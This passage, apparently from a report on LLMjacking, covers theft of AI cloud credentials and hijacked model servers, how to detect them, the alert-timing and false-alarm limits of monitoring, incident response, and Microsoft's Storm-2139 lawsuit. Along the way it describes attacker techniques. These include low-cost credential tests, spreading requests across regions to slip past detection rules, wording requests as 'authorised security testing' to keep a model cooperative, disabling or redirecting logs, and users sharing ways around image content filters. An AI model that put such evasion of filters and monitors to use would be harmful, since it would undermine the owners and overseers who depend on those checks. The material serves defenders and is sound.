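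Failed calls can also be signs of an intrusion. In the 2024 intrusion that gave LLMjacking its name, Sysdig found that the intruders deliberately set an impossible limit on the length of the answer. Such a request produces no text and costs almost nothing, but the type of error can still show whether the credential has access. An alert that counts only successful calls would miss it. Anthropic also requires new customers on Bedrock to describe their intended use before they call a Claude model, and one of the programs McCloskey examined recognises the error that an account gets if nobody has done so. If that error appears at a company that doesn't use Claude, somebody has tried to call a Claude model from the company's account.

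The test can come very soon after the theft, within ten seconds for the canary credentials that hrbrmstr planted. If the thief then offers the key for sale, the owner may have hours or days to cancel it before anyone uses it in bulk, but if the thief starts using it at once, the test gives almost no warning.

A test sent to an open model server is much weaker evidence of a takeover than one in a private cloud account, where the sender needs a working credential. Bots send these tests to every open server they can find. Stevens (2026), in *How many states are there in the United States?*, reports that his honeypots kept receiving that question from people looking for models they could use for free. Between February and June 2026, the honeypots in Zenity Labs' *Scanning for AI* recorded tens of thousands of similar checks from hundreds of addresses. Such a test doesn't show that anyone has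 taken over the server, but the owner should put the server behind a password.

### Signs of a takeover under way

The Sysdig case mentioned earlier, in which an intruder turned narrow permissions into administrator access, shows most of the later signs. *AI-assisted cloud intrusion achieves admin access in 8 minutes* (Brucato and Clark, 2026) describes the attack, which took place on 28 November 2025. The intruder called nine models from five companies, including text models, an image generator and a model that turns text into numbers for searching. Few applications need such a mixture. Brucato and Clark call the use of a model that nobody in the account otherwise uses "a red flag", though a developer trying out a new release would produce the same sign.

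Activity in a new region can also be a sign of intrusion, but it is easy to misread. Amazon can spread requests across regions to find spare capacity, and the intruder used this feature. The activity log then records the region that handled the request in a separate field, so a rule that checks only the main region field would miss it. Legitimate applications use the same feature, so an alert on every new region would go off whenever Amazon moved their traffic.

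The intruder also acted under 19 identities. Five were user accounts, and the other 14 were sessions under six roles, which are sets of permissions that a user or program can take on temporarily. The intruder created new access keys for four existing users, and the fifth user was new and had administrator rights. A rule that examines one identity at a time would have caught only a fraction of this activity. Grouping the calls by network address wouldn't have helped, because the intruder changed address with each request. But the activity log records which identity created each key and took on each role, so an investigator can trace the activity from one identity to the next. The intruder also named some of the sessions "pwned" and "escalation".

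A sudden rise in volume is the easiest sign to detect, but it comes late. Suppose the shop's assistant receives 100,000 messages a month, or about 139 an hour, and an alert goes off at ten times that rate. The reseller in Google's November report, who made 17 calls a second, would trigger it in under 90 seconds. A thief who made 139 calls an hour would only double the traffic, so the alert would never go off and the shop would pay for an extra 100,000 calls a month. The shop could set the alert at twice the average, but then it would go off on busy Saturdays.

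Detecting a change of subject or language usually requires reading the text of the requests. If a kettle shop's assistant starts receiving long requests about network software, somebody is probably using it for something else. Language is a weaker clue for a shop with customers in many countries. Occasionally the language clue comes from other evidence, as when Brucato and Clark found comments in Serbian in code that the intruder had uploaded. A company with no Serbian-speaking developers would have good reason to investigate such comments.

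### Administrator access in eight minutes

The intruder in the Sysdig case went from stolen credentials to running altered code with administrator rights in eight minutes. In that time, the intruder searched at least ten of the victim's cloud services, tried and failed to take on roles with names like "sysadmin", and replaced an existing program's code three times before it produced a working administrator's key. Sysdig's software has rules for several of these steps, including changing program code and creating new keys.

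An alert doesn't reach a person the moment something happens. The delay has three parts:

t_alert = t_log + t_rule + t_read

Here t_log is the time before the entry appears in the log, t_rule is the wait until the next check, and t_read is the time until somebody opens the alert. AWS warns that an event may take "a short while" to show up in searches. Many rules also run at intervals. For example, *AWS Bedrock Model Invocation Logging Disabled or Modified*, a rule published on detection.fyi, looks back over the last six minutes of activity. Suppose entries arrive after three minutes, the rule runs every five minutes, and the engineer on duty takes ten minutes to open the alert. She might not open it until 18 minutes after the first suspicious call, ten minutes after the intruder became an administrator.

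Periodic scans of a company's cloud settings are slower still. *Detect Amazon Bedrock Misconfigurations with Datadog Cloud Security* (2025) gives intervals of between 15 minutes and two hours. With a scan every 15 minutes, the chance that one starts during an eight-minute attack is 53 per cent. With a scan every two hours, it is 7 per cent. But these scans look for dangerous settings, which usually exist before an attack begins. The stolen credentials in the Sysdig case came from publicly readable storage, and even a scan every two hours could have found that storage before anyone exploited it.

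A late alert can still limit the damage. After becoming an administrator, the intruder copied passwords and internal data, called the nine models, and rented a machine with graphics processors for $32.77 an hour. Files left in the victim's storage also contained a plan for a backdoor, a web address that would have given new Bedrock credentials to anyone who visited it. The user account it needed never existed, which indicates that the intruder lost access before setting it up. To prevent what happened in the first eight minutes, the shop needs software that responds automatically, or permissions that an intruder cannot escalate.

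### What the text gave away on an exposed server

The text of requests can show why somebody called a model, while account activity shows only which model they called. On 12 June 2026, Sysdig's researchers watched somebody use an open Ollama server to run the automated hacking tool that Morin later told IT Brew about. According to *LLMjacking evolved* (Clark, 2026), the tool sent its full instructions to the model with every request, so the researchers could reconstruct all of its stages, from identifying the software on a target to extracting passwords from stolen files, without having a copy of the program.

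The text also showed how the tool developed. New stages kept appearing during the session on 12 June, which lasted about eight and a half hours. The developer rewrote the stage that read web pages twice, using each version dozens of times before replacing it. When the tool came back two days later, it had all the additions from the start. It requested at least seven models by name, including three from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google that couldn't run on Ollama. Clark infers that the developer had built the tool for paid services and then switched it to a free one.

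Each request described the work as authorised security testing. Clark treats that as wording meant to keep the model cooperative, and a monitor that accepted it would have been useless. The targets were more informative, since they were all on private networks and the applications were invented for practice, which meant nobody outside was under attack. Clark concludes that the purpose is unclear and could be legitimate, although it is not legitimate to use somebody else's server without permission.

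Zenity Labs' *Bring Your Own Agent* describes a case in which a list of tools gave a similar insight. On 19 March 2026, somebody connected to an exposed Ollama server and sent it definitions of 150 tools for attacking networks and websites. A model can use only the tools described in the request, so an agent has to declare them in advance. The shop's assistant needs only two tools, so a request that declares 150 others is clearly misuse.

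Both discoveries depended on researchers who were recording the servers' traffic. Clark cites a count of roughly 175,000 exposed Ollama servers in more than 130 countries and says their owners are usually not watching. Defenders can read an agent's instructions only if the text passes through a server they can observe. In May 2026 Sysdig had investigated another agent-driven attack, in which the agent reached an internal database. Its model ran elsewhere, so the researchers could see what the agent did but not its instructions.

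### SesameOp and unreadable messages

Anyone reading text logs would have learned much less about SesameOp, malware that Microsoft's incident response team discovered in July 2025. The intruders, apparently spies, had been in the victim's network for several months. Microsoft's *SesameOp* (2025), published on 3 November, describes how they relayed commands through OpenAI's Assistants API, which let developers create custom assistants and store messages for them. The intruders stored a command as a message. The malware on an infected computer fetched it, carried it out and posted the result for them to collect.

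The malware never used a model to answer a question. Its commands arrived encrypted, and it compressed and encrypted the results, so anyone who read the stored text would have found only meaningless characters. A content filter trained on harmful subjects had nothing to classify. At the victim's firewall, the traffic appeared as a connection to a well-known AI company, which many businesses make all day.

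The pattern around the messages revealed more. The malware labelled each assistant with one of three fixed words, depending on whether it should wait, fetch a command or report a result, and used the names of infected computers to tell them apart. OpenAI could in principle have searched for accounts that kept creating and deleting assistants without using a model. But an ordinary customer might do the same while testing software, so a rule based on this behaviour would need other evidence.

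Microsoft found the malware on the victim's computers while searching for copies of a programming tool that loaded unusual files. It advises companies to list which programs on which machines connect to OpenAI's address, and on how many days. Connections from a browser or a known AI application are expected, but an old programming utility that connects every day deserves a closer look. After Microsoft shared its findings, OpenAI identified and disabled an API key and an account that it believed the intruders had used. The account had made only a limited number of calls and had not used any models, so its volume of activity would not have stood out. Microsoft doesn't say whether the account was stolen or the intruders' own.

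### Ten thousand false alarms

Suppose a provider receives a million requests, 100 of them hostile. A detector catches 95 per cent of the hostile requests and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the honest ones. It raises 95 true alarms and, from the 999,900 honest requests, 9,999 false ones, so only about one alarm in 106 is true.

In general, if h is the share of requests that are hostile, d the share of those that the detector catches and f the share of honest ones that it wrongly flags, then

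share of alarms that are true = (d × h) / (d × h + f × (1 − h))

When h is tiny, the false alarms in the second term of the denominator far outnumber the true ones. Improving d hardly helps, because a perfect detector with the same f would add five true alarms without removing any false ones.

Content filters have the same difficulty, but they act automatically, and an honest customer who is blocked can rephrase her question. A person has to investigate each alarm. At two minutes each, these 10,094 alarms would take one analyst 336 hours, or about nine working weeks. The analyst would probably stop reading them carefully long before the end, as people do with approval requests.

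The provider can judge whole accounts instead of individual requests. Suppose the million requests come from 10,000 accounts and intruders have taken over ten of them. If the detector catches 95 per cent of the subverted accounts and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the others, it raises an average of 9.5 true alarms and about 10 false ones. About half the alarms are now true, and an analyst can examine all of them in a morning.

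| What the detector judges | Hostile share | Wrongly flagged | True alarms | False alarms | Alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests | 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| Requests | 1 in 10,000 | 0.1% | 95 | 1,000 | 8.7% |
| Accounts | 1 in 1,000 | 1% | 9.5 | 100 | 8.7% |
| Accounts | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% | 9.5 | 10 | 49% |

The middle rows separate two causes of the improvement. The share of accounts that are subverted is ten times the share of requests that are hostile, and the assumed rate of wrong flags is ten times lower. The lower rate needs a justification, because counting accounts instead of requests does not by itself reduce it.

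More evidence about each account can help the provider tell subverted accounts from honest ones. If every account sends 100 requests and the detector wrongly flags 1 per cent of them, an honest account gets one wrong flag on average. If the provider raises an alarm only after six flags, and wrong flags are independent, only about 0.05 per cent of honest accounts trigger an alarm, or about five out of 9,990. If each subverted account sends ten hostile requests, nearly all subverted accounts reach six flags.

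Wrong flags are not independent, however. The pharmacist who asks about poisonous doses collects six in a morning, so the real rate of wrongly flagged accounts will be higher than calculated. Waiting for six flags also takes time. A thief who sends 17 requests a second reaches six almost immediately, while someone who writes two fraudulent letters a day may take most of a week.

When a thief uses a stolen key, the shop's account contains thousands of honest customer requests as well as the thief's, so the account as a whole may look normal. The separate keys that a gateway issues help because each has its own history. The shop can also assess each customer's session separately, which the provider can't do unless the shop passes on some label for the customer.

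### Abuse that looks normal

Most of the signs above depend on the intruder behaving differently from the owner. An intruder who calls the usual model from the usual region during business hours avoids many of them. The intruder Sysdig described copied the victim's activity logs along with other data. A careful intruder could use such logs to learn what normal use looks like and imitate it, but would then have to use the service less.

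Off-purpose use by a signed-in visitor is even harder to detect. Someone who uses a shop's chatbot to write one fraudulent letter a day creates no new identity and no spike in usage. Monitoring could catch this only by identifying the fraud in the text of the letter, which may be polite and unremarkable.

A misled agent also leaves normal-looking records. In the toaster case, the activity log shows the assistant's usual identity, the usage record shows a few hundred tokens, and the refund record shows an ordinary amount paid to the card used for the order. Checking refunds against the warehouse's list of returns would still expose the fraud afterwards, and would also catch an employee who invented refunds for friends.

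### When an intruder controls the logs

An administrator can usually switch logging off. Before calling any models, the intruder in Sysdig's case checked whether the account was recording text, as intruders in earlier LLMjacking cases had done. It wasn't, so they had nothing to disable. The check is a useful sign of an intrusion, because an application that answers customers has no need to look up logging settings. But tools that audit cloud settings run the same check for good reasons, so the company has to exclude them from any alert based on it.

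Text logging on Bedrock continues until somebody deletes its configuration, according to AWS. The rule on detection.fyi raises an alarm when this happens, since one settings change can disable every detector that relies on text. A separate activity log records the change. An intruder can also leave logging on but redirect the text to storage outside the company's control, so detection.fyi advises checking the destination after every change. Administrators make the same changes when they move logs or first set up the service, so somebody has to know which changes the company planned.

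Logs are more likely to survive an intrusion if the intruder doesn't have permission to access them. A company can continuously copy its logs to a second cloud account that only a few security staff can enter. Amazon lets customers send text logs only to storage in the same account, so the company has to arrange this copying separately. Amazon does suggest storing tool-action logs in a separate account, although the reason it gives is tidier organisation. The second account can also use write-once storage, which prevents anyone, including administrators, from changing or deleting a file until a set date.

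Encryption prevents someone who copies the log files from reading them without the key, but it doesn't stop an intruder from deleting them. A protected copy doesn't help with events that nobody recorded. If the intruder turns off text logging at 10:00, the copy will contain no text from after that time.

A company can look for gaps in its text log by comparing it with its activity log. Suppose the activity log has 5,000 successful calls to a model on Tuesday but the text log has only 3,200. Either somebody switched off text logging for part of the day or some calls went through a region where it was never on. Both are worth investigating, and an intruder who wanted to hide the gap would have to falsify two records in different places.

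### The cost of keeping conversations

Text logs are both valuable and dangerous to a defender because they contain so much. Customers give the shop's assistant their addresses, describe illnesses to explain a late return, and sometimes paste in card numbers that nobody asked for. Staff who use a coding assistant send it much more. OffSeq's *The Coding-Agent Trap* summarises a case from August 2026 in which someone had added a researcher's honeypot to a collection of "free" model servers. A real programmer's coding agent then connected to it and sent the session history, file contents, working directory names and a list of the agent's tools.

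A company's own text log can contain all of this for every employee. An intruder like the one Sysdig described, who collected log data as well as passwords, would find it among the most useful things in the account. Datadog's *Bedrock model invocation logging should be enabled and stored in restricted-access S3* therefore checks both that logging is on and that the logs are stored privately. Prowler's *Bedrock model invocation logging enabled*, a check in an open-source tool for auditing cloud settings, recommends encrypting the logs, limiting who can read them and keeping them for a fixed period. It also recommends separation of duties, so that the person who runs the service can't alter its logs.

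If the shop deletes conversations after 30 days, a thief can steal at most a month of them, but an investigator can't read older ones either. The SesameOp intruders had been in the network for several months before anybody noticed. The shop can keep full text for a month and the activity log, which contains no conversations, for a year or more. It would then lose the text of an old attack but could still work out when the attack began and which identities were involved.

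Another option is to run the detector as messages arrive and store only the flagged conversations. This protects most customers' privacy, but the company will have no text from new kinds of attack that the detector doesn't recognise. Automatically removing names and card numbers loses less information, since a request for attack software is still recognisable without them. It will miss some personal details, because people describe themselves in ways that no list of patterns covers. The company should also tell employees and customers that it keeps their conversations, because otherwise they may only find out after a leak.

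### What only the provider can see

A program that tests a list of stolen credentials might leave only one four-token request in each company's activity log, which an engineer could easily dismiss as a colleague's experiment. The provider, however, can see the same request arriving on hundreds of unrelated accounts within an hour. Even if the sender changes IP address every time, the provider can link the requests by their identical wording and length limit, if it is allowed to examine them.

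Datadog Security Labs' *Autonomous offensive security agents, impactful application flaws, and fwd:cloudsec videos* summarises a study in which Anthropic analysed 832 accounts it had linked to malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The number doesn't show how well Anthropic detects misuse, because nobody knows how many accounts it missed. It also isn't a count of hijackings, since attackers can pay for their own accounts.

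The provider knows less than its customers do about how they intend to use its models. If a kettle shop's account suddenly starts producing computer code, an attacker may have taken it over, or the shop may have hired a programmer. The shop can find out by emailing its staff, but the provider has to guess or ask. Deployers can make guessing easier by telling the provider which models and regions they expect to use, or by blocking the rest.

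A provider also can't monitor models it doesn't host, so the owners of self-hosted servers have to do their own monitoring. When a provider does detect a stolen key, its warning has to reach somebody who can act on it. Many companies registered their accounts with the email address of the developer who first tried the model. If that developer has since left, the warning may go unread while the thief keeps using the key.

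## Cutting off access and going to court

When a warning about a stolen key reaches somebody at the shop, the first step is to cancel the key. The support assistant uses the same key, so it stops working until a developer installs a new one. In a planned replacement, the developer would install the new key first, but during a theft that gives the thief extra time. After cancelling the old key, the developer should try it to confirm that the provider rejects it. Cline, for example, cancelled the wrong token, and somebody used the exposed one days later.

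### The order of response

Cancelling a cloud key doesn't always end the sessions that a thief has opened with it. If the shop cancels the key at 10:00, a token issued at 9:50 that lasts an hour may still work until 10:50. At the rate of the reseller in Google's November report, the thief could make about 50,000 more model calls in that time. The second step is therefore to end live sessions, for example with a rule that rejects every session opened before a chosen time. Legitimate staff and programs then have to authenticate again.

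Next, the shop removes the identities that the intruder created. An investigator starts with the stolen credential and uses the activity log to list every user, key and role session that the intruder created or took on with it. She does the same for each item on the list until she finds nothing new. In the Sysdig case, the intruder used 19 identities. An intruder with administrator rights can create new identities while the investigator deletes the old ones, so the shop may first need an account-wide rule that lets only a few named people create identities or call models.

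The shop can switch logging back on at any point, but it has to check the settings again after removing the intruder's identities, because until then the intruder can switch logging off.

Finding out what the service produced or disclosed usually takes longest. If the shop kept no text log, the provider may have a temporary copy. Microsoft's Azure OpenAI Service, which rents out OpenAI's models, normally stores requests and answers for up to 30 days to detect abuse, according to Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025), a filing in a lawsuit over stolen keys. Only authorised Microsoft employees can read this text for abuse reviews, and only after the monitoring system flags it, so the shop would need to get Microsoft's help quickly. If the assistant disclosed customers' addresses, European data-protection law may give the shop 72 hours to tell a regulator.

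In a case like the toaster refund, where nobody stole a credential, the shop instead suspends the refund tool, removes the stranger's message from everywhere the assistant might read it again, and searches for similar messages. It then compares recent refunds with the warehouse's list of returns.

### Why revoking one key may not be enough

A new key is no safer than the old one if the attacker can still reach the system that stores it. *When AI infrastructure becomes the target* (Gund and Maniath, 2026) examines attacks on exposed AI systems in which intruders exploited LiteLLM gateways, collected credentials and gained lasting access. After such an attack, the operator has to rebuild the gateway from a clean copy and replace every key it held, even for services that show no sign of abuse.

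Changing staff passwords doesn't stop an attacker who is using a program's identity. *Storm-3168* (Weizman and Mudi, 2026) describes attacks through compromised service principals, which are identities for programs on Microsoft's Azure cloud. The attackers used them to explore Azure environments, delete resources and get more credentials. Victims also need backups that the stolen identity couldn't reach.

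Some sellers have so many accounts that losing one hardly matters. *Computer Crime*, from internetcases, summarises a suit in which Microsoft accused two people of creating more than 580 fraudulent customer accounts to obtain certificates that make software look trustworthy, then selling the certificates to other criminals.

The stolen keys may also belong to different companies, in which case no single deployer can cut the thief off. In July 2024, Microsoft's AI incident team learned that somebody was using a customer's key to make sexualised images of celebrities. The team revoked the key, but more customers' keys soon appeared on an anonymous message board, as Microsoft reported in May 2025.

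### The allegations against Storm-2139

Microsoft sued the suspected members of Storm-2139, its name for the network behind these images. The fullest account of the case is Microsoft's amended complaint of 27 February 2025, and the claims taken from it below are one side's allegations.

Microsoft alleges that the group stole API keys from several Azure customers, including companies in Pennsylvania and New Jersey. It admits in the complaint that it doesn't know exactly how the group got all of them. But in *Taking legal action to protect the public from abusive AI-generated content*, Masada, a lawyer in Microsoft's Digital Crimes Unit, writes that the group used exposed credentials taken from public websites.

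The group allegedly built two programs. One let users request images from DALL·E, OpenAI's image model, through a simple form, without writing code. The other ran on a server between the users and Microsoft. It passed on their requests, which carried stolen keys, and saved the images on a rented computer in Virginia. Microsoft alleges that the defendants made thousands of harmful images this way, including sexual images of celebrities who had not consented.

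According to Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI*, some members of the network supplied the tools to others, often at several levels of service and price. The complaint describes six people as suppliers and seven as users. Four of the users allegedly made harmful images. The other three gained access unlawfully but don't appear to have made anything that broke Microsoft's content rules, so their case is closer to ordinary theft of service.

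### Which protections failed

The Azure OpenAI Service had several layers of protection, and the complaint describes each in some detail.

| Protection | What it was meant to do | What happened, according to Microsoft |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of customers | Admit only customers who meet Microsoft's criteria | The group used the accounts of customers who already had access |
| API key | Show which customer is making a request | The stolen keys were valid |
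| Content filters | Block hateful, sexual, violent or self-harm content in requests and answers | They rejected some requests, but users found others that got through |
| Rewriting of image requests | Make requests safer, for example when they ask for public figures | The group's software tried to prevent it |
| Abuse monitoring | Spot suspicious patterns, have staff review them and warn or suspend the customer | Microsoft noticed the misuse in late July 2024 |
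| Origin label in each image | Record that Microsoft's service made the image | The group's software could remove it, but labels on many images helped investigators |

The most serious failure involved the key, because a valid key got the group past both authentication and the approval process. Only the guardrails remained, and people could keep trying to get around them. The group's software reported when a filter had rejected a request, and users shared the methods that worked. The complaint gives no total for blocked requests, so nobody can calculate the filters' failure rate from it.

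Microsoft doesn't say whether its abuse monitoring or something else revealed the misuse. When the monitoring process finds abuse, it emails the customer and may suspend the customer's access. If the key was stolen, as in this case, the email is a useful warning, but a suspension cuts off the victim while the thief moves on to another key.

### From the first key to four named defendants

The alleged misuse ran for 53 days, from 26 July to at least 17 September 2024. Microsoft told the court that the misuse would have continued if it had not cancelled and replaced the customers' credentials. Because Microsoft's store holds requests for only 30 days, by 17 September it would have held none from July unless somebody had saved them separately.

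Microsoft filed suit in a federal court in Virginia against ten people it could not yet name. Law360's *Microsoft Corporation v. Does 4-10 Operating an Azure Abuse Network* gives the filing date as 19 December 2024. None of the four people Microsoft later named appears to live in the United States, but an American court could still reach the group's infrastructure. The group's websites depended on two companies in Reston, Virginia, that run the .org and .net address systems, and the rented computer that stored the images was also in Virginia.

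The court let Microsoft seize a website that the group relied on, and the filings became public on 10 January 2025. Members of the group then speculated about who the unnamed defendants were. Some posted personal details of Microsoft's lawyers, and suspected members emailed the lawyers to blame one another. Microsoft says this quarrel helped it identify people.

On 27 February Microsoft named four defendants, who appear to live in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It had also identified a supplier in Illinois but dropped that person from the civil suit to avoid complicating any criminal case. The Record's *Microsoft names developers behind illicit AI used in deepfake scheme* reported that the company was preparing to refer members of the network to US and foreign law enforcement agencies.

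### The legal claims

The most direct of Microsoft's seven claims is that the defendants used its computers without permission, which the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act forbids. For this claim, Microsoft alleges a loss of at least $5,000 within a year, counting months of work by its staff and lawyers.

Two more claims rest on the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which forbids people to break a digital lock on copyrighted work or to supply tools for breaking one. Microsoft argues that its cloud software is the copyrighted work and its system of keys is the lock. Damages can range from $200 to $2,500 for each act, and Microsoft alleges at least 2,500 acts under each claim, so each could be worth between

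2,500 × $200 = $500,000

and

2,500 × $2,500 = $6,250,000

The defendants could argue that they used genuine keys and so did not bypass any security barrier. American courts have disagreed about whether using somebody else's valid password breaks this law.

Microsoft's trademark claim concerns the origin label, which names Microsoft inside each image. The label is accurate, because Microsoft's service made the images, but Microsoft argues that people who see the label may believe the company approved the images.

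The broadest claim is under the Racketeer Influenced and Corrupt Organizations Act, a law aimed at organised crime. Microsoft has to show that the defendants worked together as a lasting enterprise and committed a pattern of crimes, in this case fraud over the internet and fraud with stolen access codes. If Microsoft wins on this claim, the court triples the damages.

The last two claims come from Virginia law. One is trespass, which here means interfering with Microsoft's servers. The other is that the defendants interfered with Microsoft's contracts by spending its customers' money.

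### How the case stands

There is no known ruling on whether these allegations are true. Law360 lists the case under a title that matches the amended complaint, which suggests that the court accepted the new version. Microsoft's *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008*, a history of its cases up to June 2026, reports that the court allowed the company to seize the group's domains, but mentions no judgment, arrest or conviction. It reports arrests and prison sentences after other suits, so it would probably have included any that followed this one.

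The case may end without a trial. Microsoft's *Amadey-StealC* (2026), a notice to unnamed defendants in a different suit, says they have 21 days to respond and may otherwise lose by default. In an older Microsoft suit, *Microsoft Corp. v. John Does 1-2* (2021), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of New York granted a default judgment and made permanent an order it had issued nearly 18 months earlier. Such a judgment would give Microsoft legal control over the group's websites, but it would be weak evidence for the allegations because nobody would have contested them.

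### Who pays for a thief's requests

Microsoft alleges that the Storm-2139 defendants emptied its customers' balances, and it also counts the service the defendants took as its own loss. Microsoft does not say in the complaint whether it refunded the customers, so it is unclear who ultimately bore the loss. In its May 2025 article, Microsoft mentions helping the affected customers improve their security but does not mention refunds.

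The Microsoft Customer Agreement, as quoted in the complaint, requires the customer to control "access to, and use of, the Products by End Users" and makes the customer responsible for use that breaks the agreement. These terms clearly cover an employee who misuses the shop's model, but a thief is a harder case. The shop could argue that it never made the thief a user, and Microsoft could reply that a shop that left its key on a public website failed to control access.

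Microsoft's own choices weaken that reply. It advises customers to use its sign-in system, Entra ID, instead of API keys for any service in regular use, but keys are the default on most Azure services. One of the warnings Microsoft quotes to the court is about "unauthorized use of your search service", so it was apparently written for another product.

Model providers appear to have no common policy on refunds, and Google gave little hope of a refund to the victim of the $82,314 theft or to the Polish taxi company. US law limits a credit card holder's liability for unauthorised charges to $50, which gives card companies a strong reason to detect fraud. A model provider that can pass the whole bill to its customer has less reason to do so, although it risks losing the customer.

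A deployer has the best chance of changing these terms before it signs. It can ask for a hard cap that the provider must enforce and a clause that makes the provider pay for any use above the cap. A small deployer is unlikely to get either, so its own spending limits matter more.

### The EU AI Act's security duty

The European Union's AI Act addresses hijacking by regulating how companies build some AI systems. Article 15 requires high-risk systems, such as those that assess people's creditworthiness or sort job applications, to withstand attempts by unauthorised outsiders to "alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting system vulnerabilities". This requirement was due to apply in August 2026, but the EU has postponed it to 2 December 2027 for uses like these and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules.

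The duty falls on the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name, which the Act calls the provider. A bank that builds a credit tool on another company's model can be a provider. The kettle shop's assistant would not normally count as high-risk, even if it paid many refunds to strangers.

Article 15 fits some kinds of hijacking better than others. An attacker who plants a sentence to make a recruitment tool favour one applicant is altering the tool's output by exploiting a weakness in it, which is close to the Article's wording. A thief with a leaked key may leave the tool unchanged and run up a bill elsewhere on the same account. A regulator could call careless storage of the key a vulnerability, but the company could answer that the tool worked as intended. The Article also doesn't settle who pays the thief's bill.

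### Do lawsuits deter?

Microsoft claims that its action against Storm-2139 had a "powerful deterrent impact". The strongest evidence for this is how frightened some members seemed once the case became public. Yet Microsoft's complaint told the court that the defendants would probably resume their attacks if they got more stolen keys. Microsoft had a reason to make each statement, since it wanted to discourage other criminals and had to persuade the court that it needed an injunction.

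Microsoft says that replacing the keys ended the theft from Azure customers in September 2024, three months before it sued. These dates suggest that the suit did not stop the theft. The suit may have helped to end the rest of the operation, which Microsoft alleges continued in some form until at least January 2025, the month the filings became public.

A lawsuit can take away a group's tools even if it deters no one. After Microsoft seized the infrastructure of a group that had created about 750 million fraudulent Microsoft accounts, fraudulent sign-ups fell by about 60 per cent. This is a large effect, though Microsoft measured it on its own service. In its case history, Microsoft describes such work as "often continuous, not one-and-done".

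Prison is more likely to discourage the next seller than losing a website is. In November 2024 Microsoft announced the seizure of 240 web domains that a group was using to sell phishing kits, and in February 2026 an Egyptian court sentenced members of the group to two or three years in prison. Arrests in Nigeria in December 2025 followed another Microsoft lawsuit. These cases concerned stolen passwords rather than AI services, but they show that living outside the United States doesn't always protect a defendant.

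People who buy stolen access face much less risk than those who sell it. In a simple model, the law deters somebody if

p × S > G

where p is the chance of punishment, S is its cost and G is what the person gains. One email to Microsoft's lawyers claimed that a single relay for stolen keys had over 3,500 users. Nobody has verified the number, but if it were right and all seven users in the complaint came from that relay, p would be 0.2 per cent. Somebody who saved $100 a month by buying stolen access would gain $1,200 a year, so the penalty would have to exceed $600,000 to outweigh it. The suppliers' risk looks far higher, since Microsoft had traced all six of those it accused to a particular country within seven months. A provider with a limited budget for lawsuits therefore has good reason to spend it on sellers.

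Google still found resale services operating in November 2026, so lawsuits had not ended the trade. They may have reduced it, but nobody knows how many sellers there would have been without them. Sellers would probably have raised their prices if they had become much more afraid of being caught. The marketplace that Cohen and Fogel described in January offered discounts of 40 to 60 per cent, and the reseller in Google's later report charged 40 to 76 per cent less than legitimate services. These figures give no sign that stolen access had become more expensive, though the comparison is rough because the two sold different packages.
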